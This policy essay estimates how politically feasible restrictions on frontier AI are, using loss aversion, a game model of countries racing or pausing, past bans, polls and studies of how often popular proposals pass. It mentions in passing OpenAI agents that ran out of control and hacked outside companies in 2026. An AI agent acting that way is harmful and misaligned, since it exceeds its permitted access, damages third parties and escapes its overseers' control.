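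People who argue that a slowdown would endanger the American lead in AI take that lead as their reference point, so any slowdown looks to them like giving something up. US voters mostly choose safety over the lead when pollsters make them pick. Officials may give the lead more weight than voters do because opponents would blame them for losing it.

The US government has nevertheless accepted some delay. In about five weeks up to mid-July 2026, it intervened twice to restrict or delay access to frontier models. These measures limited who could use a model, but companies could presumably keep developing better ones, so the United States gave up little of its lead. Officials seem to object to caution mainly when it lets a rival catch up.

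If that is right, an agreement that also bound China should meet less resistance than an American cap. But Lundgren and Tallberg found little public demand for international rules in China or the United States. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation, and Americans had no clear preference.

### Competition explains most of it

Loss aversion isn't needed to explain anything in this record. Suppose a six-month pause gives a company added safety that it values at $5 billion. Pausing alone would cost it $10 billion as customers left, but pausing along with everyone else would cost $2 billion. Managers who weigh losses and gains equally (λ = 1) would refuse to pause alone but support a shared pause. Managers who weigh losses 1.955 times as heavily as gains (λ = 1.955) would do the same, since the shared pause would feel to them like a cost of $3.9 billion. The two groups would disagree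 only if the shared pause cost between about $2.6 billion and $5 billion.

Offering companies compensation would be one way to test whether loss aversion or competition explains their resistance to a slowdown. Managers who care only about profit should accept a cap in return for the profit it costs them, but loss-averse managers would hold out for more. Researchers could also compare companies that had planned for a delay with companies that had not. If the delay cost both groups the same amount of money but the second group fought it harder, disappointed expectations would be the likely reason. Until someone runs these tests, competition is the better explanation, because it also accounts for the companies' willingness to slow down together.

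### When a moratorium serves a country's own interest

Competition does not always favour racing. Roussel and colleagues model two countries that can each race towards superintelligence or pause to make it safe. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a safe rival is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control of its AI, both countries suffer a cost C. A country's expected payoff is:

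P(win) · [s₁ − (1 − s₁)C] + P(lose) · [s₂(1 − W) − (1 − s₂)C]

Here s₁ is the probability that the country keeps control if it wins, and s₂ is the rival's equivalent. Each is 1 if that country pauses and 0.85 if it races, which means a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Racing against a rival that has paused also raises a country's chance of winning.

Write s for the 0.85. If the rival pauses, a country does better by pausing too when:

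C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] · (1 − e^(−B)) · P − 1

If the rival races, it does better by pausing anyway when:

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] · (e^B − 1) · P − 1

P is the country's chance of losing when both make the same choice. B is (1 − s)/σ, where σ measures uncertainty about the technology. When σ is small, a slight advantage in capability almost guarantees victory.

For two equal countries in a winner-takes-all race (W = 1) with σ at 0.1, the first threshold is about 1.6 and the second about 8.9. Suppose both countries think that losing control would be five times as bad as winning would be good. The payoffs to one of them are:

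| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 0.50 | −0.43 |
| It races | 0.08 | −0.33 |

Each country wants to do whatever the other does, so the situation is stable if both pause or if both race. Roussel and colleagues call this situation Trust, because the outcome depends on whether each side believes the other will stop. When C is below 1.6, both countries race, even though each would be better off if both paused. When C is above 8.9, each country pauses regardless of what the other does.

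The result changes when one country is ahead. A country with an 88 percent chance of winning should pause whatever its rival does once C is above about 1.4. The weaker country keeps racing against a paused leader until C reaches about 3.6, because it sees a chance to overtake. In this model the leader therefore has the least reason to race, contrary to the assumption about leading countries in the China argument.

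The thresholds depend on assumptions that nobody can check. The 15 percent risk is based on surveys in which AI researchers disagreed widely. The model lets countries choose only once and leaves out the problem of verifying that a rival has stopped. Two of the paper's authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. But the main result doesn't depend on exact numbers. A country has a selfish reason to join a moratorium if its leaders think losing control would be bad enough.

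Roussel and colleagues argue that leaders increasingly do think so, citing expert warnings, polls and the AI safety institutes that governments founded in 2023 and 2024. But Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth. The US government's interventions that summer suggest that such views can shift again within months.

### Which loss comes to mind

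The model leaves out loss aversion, but it is easy to add. The table applies a loss-aversion coefficient (λ) of 1.955 to two equal countries and shows how large C must be, at face value, for pausing to be the better choice.

| What leaders weigh as a loss | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (λ = 1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Only falling behind | 4.1 | 18.3 |
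| Only losing control of AI | 0.8 | 4.5 |
| Both, compared with the victory they expected | 1.6 | 8.9 |

In the last row, loss aversion makes no difference. Leaders who expect to win see both defeat and catastrophe as falling short of victory, so they give both the extra weight and choose as they would have without loss aversion. It changes the decision only when exactly one of the two feels like a loss.

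Warnings about China make falling behind easy to picture, while losing control of AI can sound like a film plot. OpenAI's runaway agents made loss of control more concrete, and such incidents may influence officials more than estimates of the chance of extinction. An advocate of a moratorium could also describe human control over AI as something a country has now and could lose.

But talk of losses could backfire. In experiments by Sheffer and colleagues, politicians were much more willing to gamble when outcomes were described as deaths. An official may prefer to gamble on racing if she sees a cap as the certain loss of a lead, or if she believes disaster is coming unless her own country wins. The same official might be more cautious if she saw a cap as a sure way to keep people safe. Researchers could test this by giving every official the same odds for a cap and for a race, but describing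 the results to half of them as lives saved and to the other half as lives lost.

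## Estimating the political feasibility of four kinds of restriction

Officials who come to see losing control of AI as the greater loss would still have to get a restriction through Congress. Of four possible restrictions, mandatory testing that can delay a model's release has the best chance of becoming US federal law by the end of 2030, at about 25 to 40 percent. A temporary cap has about a 5 to 15 percent chance, a national halt to new data centres 4 to 10 percent, and a withdrawal of the frontier models people now use 1 to 3 percent. These ranges are the author's judgement, based on polls and on how often popular proposals become policy, but several of the steps from that evidence to the estimates are guesses.

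### Nine restrictions compared

| Case | In use? | Who lost most | Substitute | Support fell beforehand? | Support recovered? | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | Attached users | Newer models | Not measured | Not measured | Not in 2025, but yes in 2026 |
| ChatGPT in Italy | Yes | Programmers and other users | Other chatbots | No warning | Not measured | Four weeks, until OpenAI complied |
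| TikTok in the US | Yes | Users and owners | Rival apps | Yes, mostly early | No | Less than a day |
| CFC sprays | Yes | CFC producers | Good | No sign of it | Little to recover from | Yes |
| Incandescent bulbs in the US | Yes | Households | Poor, then good | Unclear | Slightly | Cancelled, then reinstated |
| Stockholm road charge | Yes (free roads) | Regular drivers | Public transport | Yes | Yes | Yes |
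| New York road charge | Yes (free roads) | Regular drivers | Public transport | Probably | Partly | So far |
| US supersonic airliner | No | Builders and workers | Ordinary jets | Not measured | Not measured | Yes |
| GM crops in the EU | Hardly | Seed companies and exporters | Ordinary crops | Not measured | Worry faded | Mostly |

Support clearly recovered only in Stockholm and, to a lesser extent, New York City, where a restriction took effect and stayed in force. Americans never lived under a TikTok ban long enough to get used to it. A good substitute seems to have kept complaints down, as it did with spray cans, but it didn't guarantee that a restriction would last, since the TikTok ban collapsed even though users had other apps.

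These nine cases could mislead in several ways. They are well documented partly because people fought over them, so restrictions that nobody minded are probably under-represented. Proposals that politicians dropped at the first sign of anger are also missing, which makes restrictions look more durable than they are. The two technologies that few people had used also offered most people little benefit, so the table can't show which of those facts made the restrictions last. Two cases are also very few, since both restrictions would last a quarter of the time even if each had only an even chance of lasting.

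### From a poll to a vote

Polls usually ask about a policy in the abstract, while voters at the ballot box may think harder about what will change. Barber and colleagues found in *Status Quo Bias in Ballot Wording* that wording a ballot measure to draw attention to the status quo can lower support by 5 to 8 percentage points. Subtracting 5 to 8 points from a poll result is a simple way to allow for status quo bias.

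The right adjustment may be smaller once a public debate has begun. Morisi, Colombo and De Angelis (2019), in *Who is afraid of a change?*, reminded some voters during a referendum campaign that a reform would change the status quo. The reminder lowered support only among right-wing voters and had no effect when voters also saw campaign arguments. A proposal to cap AI would attract plenty of arguments, but many would be about China or jobs and could lower support for other reasons.

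Status quo bias probably helps the side that wants to restrict data centres. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and chose to limit them in 40, according to *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026). A "yes" vote restricted data centres in 28 of the measures and allowed or supported them in the other 13, so at least 27 restrictions passed and at least 12 measures in favour of data centres failed. If people had simply disliked voting for change, some of the restrictions should have failed. These voters seem to have treated their town without a new data centre as the status quo.

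The results overstate how heavily the whole country would vote against data centres. Montminy cites a September count in which residents' petitions had put 31 of 38 measures on the ballot, so most votes took place where opponents were already organised. No state voted on a statewide measure. The only one filed for 2026 was an Ohio amendment to ban data centres above 25 megawatts, and its supporters did not collect the required 413,487 signatures in time.

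Opinion about data centres is also changing too fast for any adjustment for wording to capture. POLITICO's *Data center backlash builds as midterms near* (2026) reports that opposition to a data centre within three miles of home rose from 28 percent in January to 50 percent in October. Yet *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) had already reported 70 percent opposition in a Gallup poll published in May, with 48 percent of all Americans strongly opposed. The pollsters asked different questions, and few people said they knew a lot about data centres in a survey reported in CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area*. People who know little about a subject are more likely to be influenced by how a pollster describes it.

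### How often popular policies pass

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 survey questions about proposed policy changes, asked between 1981 and 2002, and checked whether each change took place within four years. They defined affluent Americans as people at the 90th income percentile.

| Support for a change | Share of proposals adopted |
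|---|---|
| A narrow majority of the public | About 30% |
| 80% of the public | About 43% |
| One in five affluent Americans | About 18% |
| Four in five affluent Americans | About 45% |

Even very popular changes therefore fail more often than they pass. Gilens and Page went further and argued that average citizens have almost no independent influence. When their statistical model included the views of middle-income people, affluent people and interest groups together, the coefficient was 0.76 for affluent people and 0.03 for middle-income people.

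Bashir (2015) replied that the model can't reliably separate the influence of the two income groups, because they want nearly the same things. The correlation between their levels of support is 0.94, or 0.78 after Gilens and Page's correction for survey error. In his simulations, the model often found that the middle group had no influence even when he had given it a good deal. However, he kept only about one in twenty of the data sets he generated, and those had unusually weak links between middle-income opinion and policy. Without that selection and another step that weakened the links, the false result appeared less than 1 percent of the time. His stronger criticism is that the model explains less than a tenth of the variation in which policies pass.

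Majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90 percent of the proposals, according to Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?*. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53 percent of the time and the middle 47 percent. These counts, together with figures from Bashir, are enough to work out the adoption rate for each combination of views:

| | Majority of the middle in favour | Majority of the middle opposed |
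|---|---|---|
| Majority of the affluent in favour | 39% | 37% |
| Majority of the affluent opposed | 26% | 23% |

The adoption rate is 13 or 14 points higher when a majority of affluent people support a proposal, but only 2 or 3 points higher when a majority of middle-income people do. These differences fit Gilens and Page's view better than the 53–47 split does. The split is nearly even because most proposals fail and, when the two groups disagreed, the middle-income group more often opposed change. But the rates for proposals on which they disagreed come from only 78 and 107 cases, so each could be off by about ten points.

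The newest criticism concerns a different part of this research. In earlier work, Gilens looked only at proposals on which income groups differed by more than 10 points, and found that policy ignored poorer people. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, shows that this choice can hide their influence through Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within each of two groups disappears when someone combines them. Here is an invented example:

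| Support among poorer people | Adopted, where the affluent are keener | Adopted, where the affluent are less keen | Adopted, all proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | None at this level | 40% |
| 60% | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| 80% | None at this level | 40% | 40% |

In both middle columns, proposals are more likely to pass when more poor people support them. But in the last column, which gives each kind of proposal equal weight, their support appears to make no difference. Enns found that the opinion of the public as a whole predicted policy at least as well as the positions of business groups did. In an earlier article, *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, Enns also found that policy ends up about where it would if politicians listened only to the middle class.

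None of these studies measures the influence of the people with the most at stake in AI. Enns points out that a family at the 90th percentile earned just over $155,000 in 2022, about as much as two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California. Such a family has little in common with the head of an AI company. The 18 and 45 percent adoption rates are therefore only a rough guide to what happens when powerful people oppose or support a measure.

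### A temporary cap, step by step

In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 63 percent of voters preferred a temporary cap to no regulation. Subtracting 5 to 8 points for status quo bias leaves 55 to 58 percent. Gilens and Page's two rates for the whole public give a simple rule, if adoption rises in a straight line from 30 percent at half support to 43 percent at 80 percent support:

adoption rate = 30 + (13/30) · (support − 50)

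This gives a chance of 32 to 33 percent. If elites were strongly opposed, the chance would be closer to 18 percent. So when Congress has to choose between a cap and nothing, the chance that it chooses the cap (*a*) is between 18 and 33 percent.

But Congress could also choose safety standards, which voters preferred to the cap by 66 percent to 21. Let q be the probability that standards are not available as a compromise, and b the chance that a cap passes when they are. Then:

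chance of a cap = q · a + (1 − q) · b

No data exist for q or b. A reasonable guess for q is 20 to 40 percent, because Congress often fails to agree on a compromise but opponents of a cap would have a strong reason to offer one. For b, 2 to 5 percent seems about right. Proposals that neither income group favoured still passed 23 percent of the time, but pollsters asked about each of those on its own, whereas this cap would compete with a much more popular alternative.

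Low estimate: 0.2 × 18 + 0.8 × 2 = 5.2 percent

High estimate: 0.4 × 33 + 0.6 × 5 = 16.2 percent

The chance of a cap depends most on whether standards are available. It would be 2 to 5 percent if they were certain to be available and 18 to 33 percent if they were certain not to be. The position of elites matters second most. If the critics are right that elites have less power to block a popular measure, 26 percent may be a better figure than 18, but using it raises the low estimate only from 5 to 7 percent.

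The adjustment for status quo bias hardly matters, since leaving it out would raise the high estimate by only about one point. It also partly double-counts lost support. Gilens and Page matched ordinary poll results to what politicians later did, so their adoption rates already reflect any support lost in between.

The method could still overestimate feasibility, because the 1,779 proposals included ideas like more financial help for college students, and stopping an industry from building its next product is a far bigger step. On the other hand, an AI accident worse than the one in July 2026 could make standards look inadequate, and a cap could then pass quickly.

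### The other three measures

| Measure | Measured support | After adjustment | Chance of federal law by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory testing that can delay releases | 65% | 57–60% | 25–40% |
| Temporary cap | 63% over no regulation, 21% over standards | 55–58%, or 13–16% | 5–15% |
| National halt to new data centres | 57% over building without AI rules, 38% over building with safeguards | No change | 4–10% |
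| Withdrawal of current frontier models | No poll; perhaps 27% | 19–22% | 1–3% |

Mandatory testing is the compromise that would prevail over other measures, so its chances depend mainly on elite support. The chief executives of three leading AI companies have published proposals for regulation, but they may resist a version that lets officials block the release of a finished model. If the chance of broad elite support is between 25 and 90 percent, and the adoption rate is 45 percent with that support and 18 percent without it, testing has a 25 to 42 percent chance of being adopted.

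The support figures for data centres come from questions about a ban in the voter's own community, and many people who oppose a data centre nearby would accept one elsewhere. *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that companies can weaken support for statewide moratoriums by promising to pay the related electricity costs and reduce local environmental damage. The estimate for a national halt uses the same formula as the estimate for the cap, with *a* at 18 to 26 percent because the industry is strongly opposed, *q* at 10 to 30 percent because compromises are easy to find, and *b* at 2 to 3 percent.

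A halt in individual states is much more likely. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) cites an October poll in which 71 percent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new construction. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that the incoming governors of Texas, Georgia and Maine have called for a pause. It also reports that political groups favouring data centres spent millions of dollars on the midterm elections with little success. That is a reason to doubt that industry opposition always wins, although blocking a bill in Congress may be easier than winning an election.

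State halts would slow frontier AI only if companies could not build elsewhere. A company turned away from Ohio might build in another state or abroad, so the most politically feasible version of this measure might also do the least for safety.

No poll has asked about taking away the chatbots people use, so the figure for withdrawal borrows from TikTok. In early 2025, 12 percent of TikTok's users and 45 percent of non-users supported a ban. About 56 percent of American adults use generative AI, so if they and the remaining 44 percent felt the same way about a withdrawal:

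0.56 × 12 + 0.44 × 45 ≈ 27 percent

Support could be higher than this, since half of chatbot users would give up chatbots for a month for about $11, and AI may frighten people more than TikTok did. But AI companies, business customers and the most committed users would fight a general withdrawal. Removing one dangerous model while its rivals stayed available would be far easier and might not need a new law. The US government had already restricted or delayed access to frontier models twice by mid-July 2026.

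### Why an international agreement is different

Gilens and Page's rates apply to proposals in Washington. A treaty also needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 of the 100 can block one that most voters want. Other governments then have to agree, and Lundgren and Tallberg found little public demand for international rules in either the United States or China.

Multiplying the American and Chinese chances of accepting a cap would be wrong too, because each country has more reason to stop if the other does. If each had a 10 percent chance of accepting, multiplying would give a 1 percent chance that both would. But if China would join 60 percent of the time once the United States had agreed, the chance would be 6 percent. An American politician who rejects a national cap for fear of China might also vote for one that bound both countries, which would raise the American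 chance above 10 percent. Whether a shared cap is more or less feasible than an American one therefore depends mostly on whether each government can check that the other has stopped, which American opinion polls don't measure.

### Making a restriction easier to accept

Leaving current models in place reduces the felt loss the most, because people who weren't expecting a better model only forgo a gain. But today's models would keep whatever dangers they have. OpenAI's agents hacked at least two outside companies in 2026, and a cap set at those agents' level of capability would have let equally capable models stay in service. Companies could also make a capped model more dangerous by running more copies of it or giving it better tools. A cap could include a power to remove an individual model after an accident. Only that model's users would face a loss, and they would still have alternatives.

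Advance notice helps people and companies stop counting on the next model, so they mind losing it less. But it also gives opponents time to organise and companies time to rush out more capable models before the deadline, as Germans stocked up on light bulbs. A government could limit this rush by applying the cap to any model still unreleased on the day of the announcement. That would protect the public better, but the notice would not help a company whose model was almost ready.

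Compensation is hard to design. Paying each of the 115 million American users of generative AI the median price of $11.48 a month would cost about $16 billion a year, and half of them would still consider it too little for losing chatbots altogether. A cap takes away much less, so users might need no payment. AI companies and their investors would ask for far more. If they expected the government to pay for cancelled models, they would have a reason to start more of them, and they could use the money to prepare for the end of the cap. Tying payments to safety research or to retraining staff would reduce these risks.

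Compensation can also weaken a restriction. When companies offer to cover a town's electricity costs, they are paying residents to accept a data centre. The offer may be fair to the town, but lower electricity bills don't make the models trained there safer.

An end date reassures people that the loss is temporary, and a trial with a vote at the end worked in Stockholm. But the restriction could expire before the safety research is finished. If that research took five years and a cap expired after two, the public would face the full risk for the remaining three. An end date may also slow hedonic adaptation, since people who expect better models in two years have less reason to stop wanting them.

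A cap could instead come up for a vote on a fixed date and continue unless Congress ended it. Status quo bias would then favor keeping the cap, an advantage that a cap with an automatic expiry would lack. But this version would be harder to pass, because opponents would know how difficult it might be to remove.

Leaving current models in place probably gains the most support for the least risk, as long as today's models are much less dangerous than the ones a cap would prevent. Long notice has the worst tradeoff between support and risk of the four, because companies are likely to use the extra months to release the models the cap is meant to stop.
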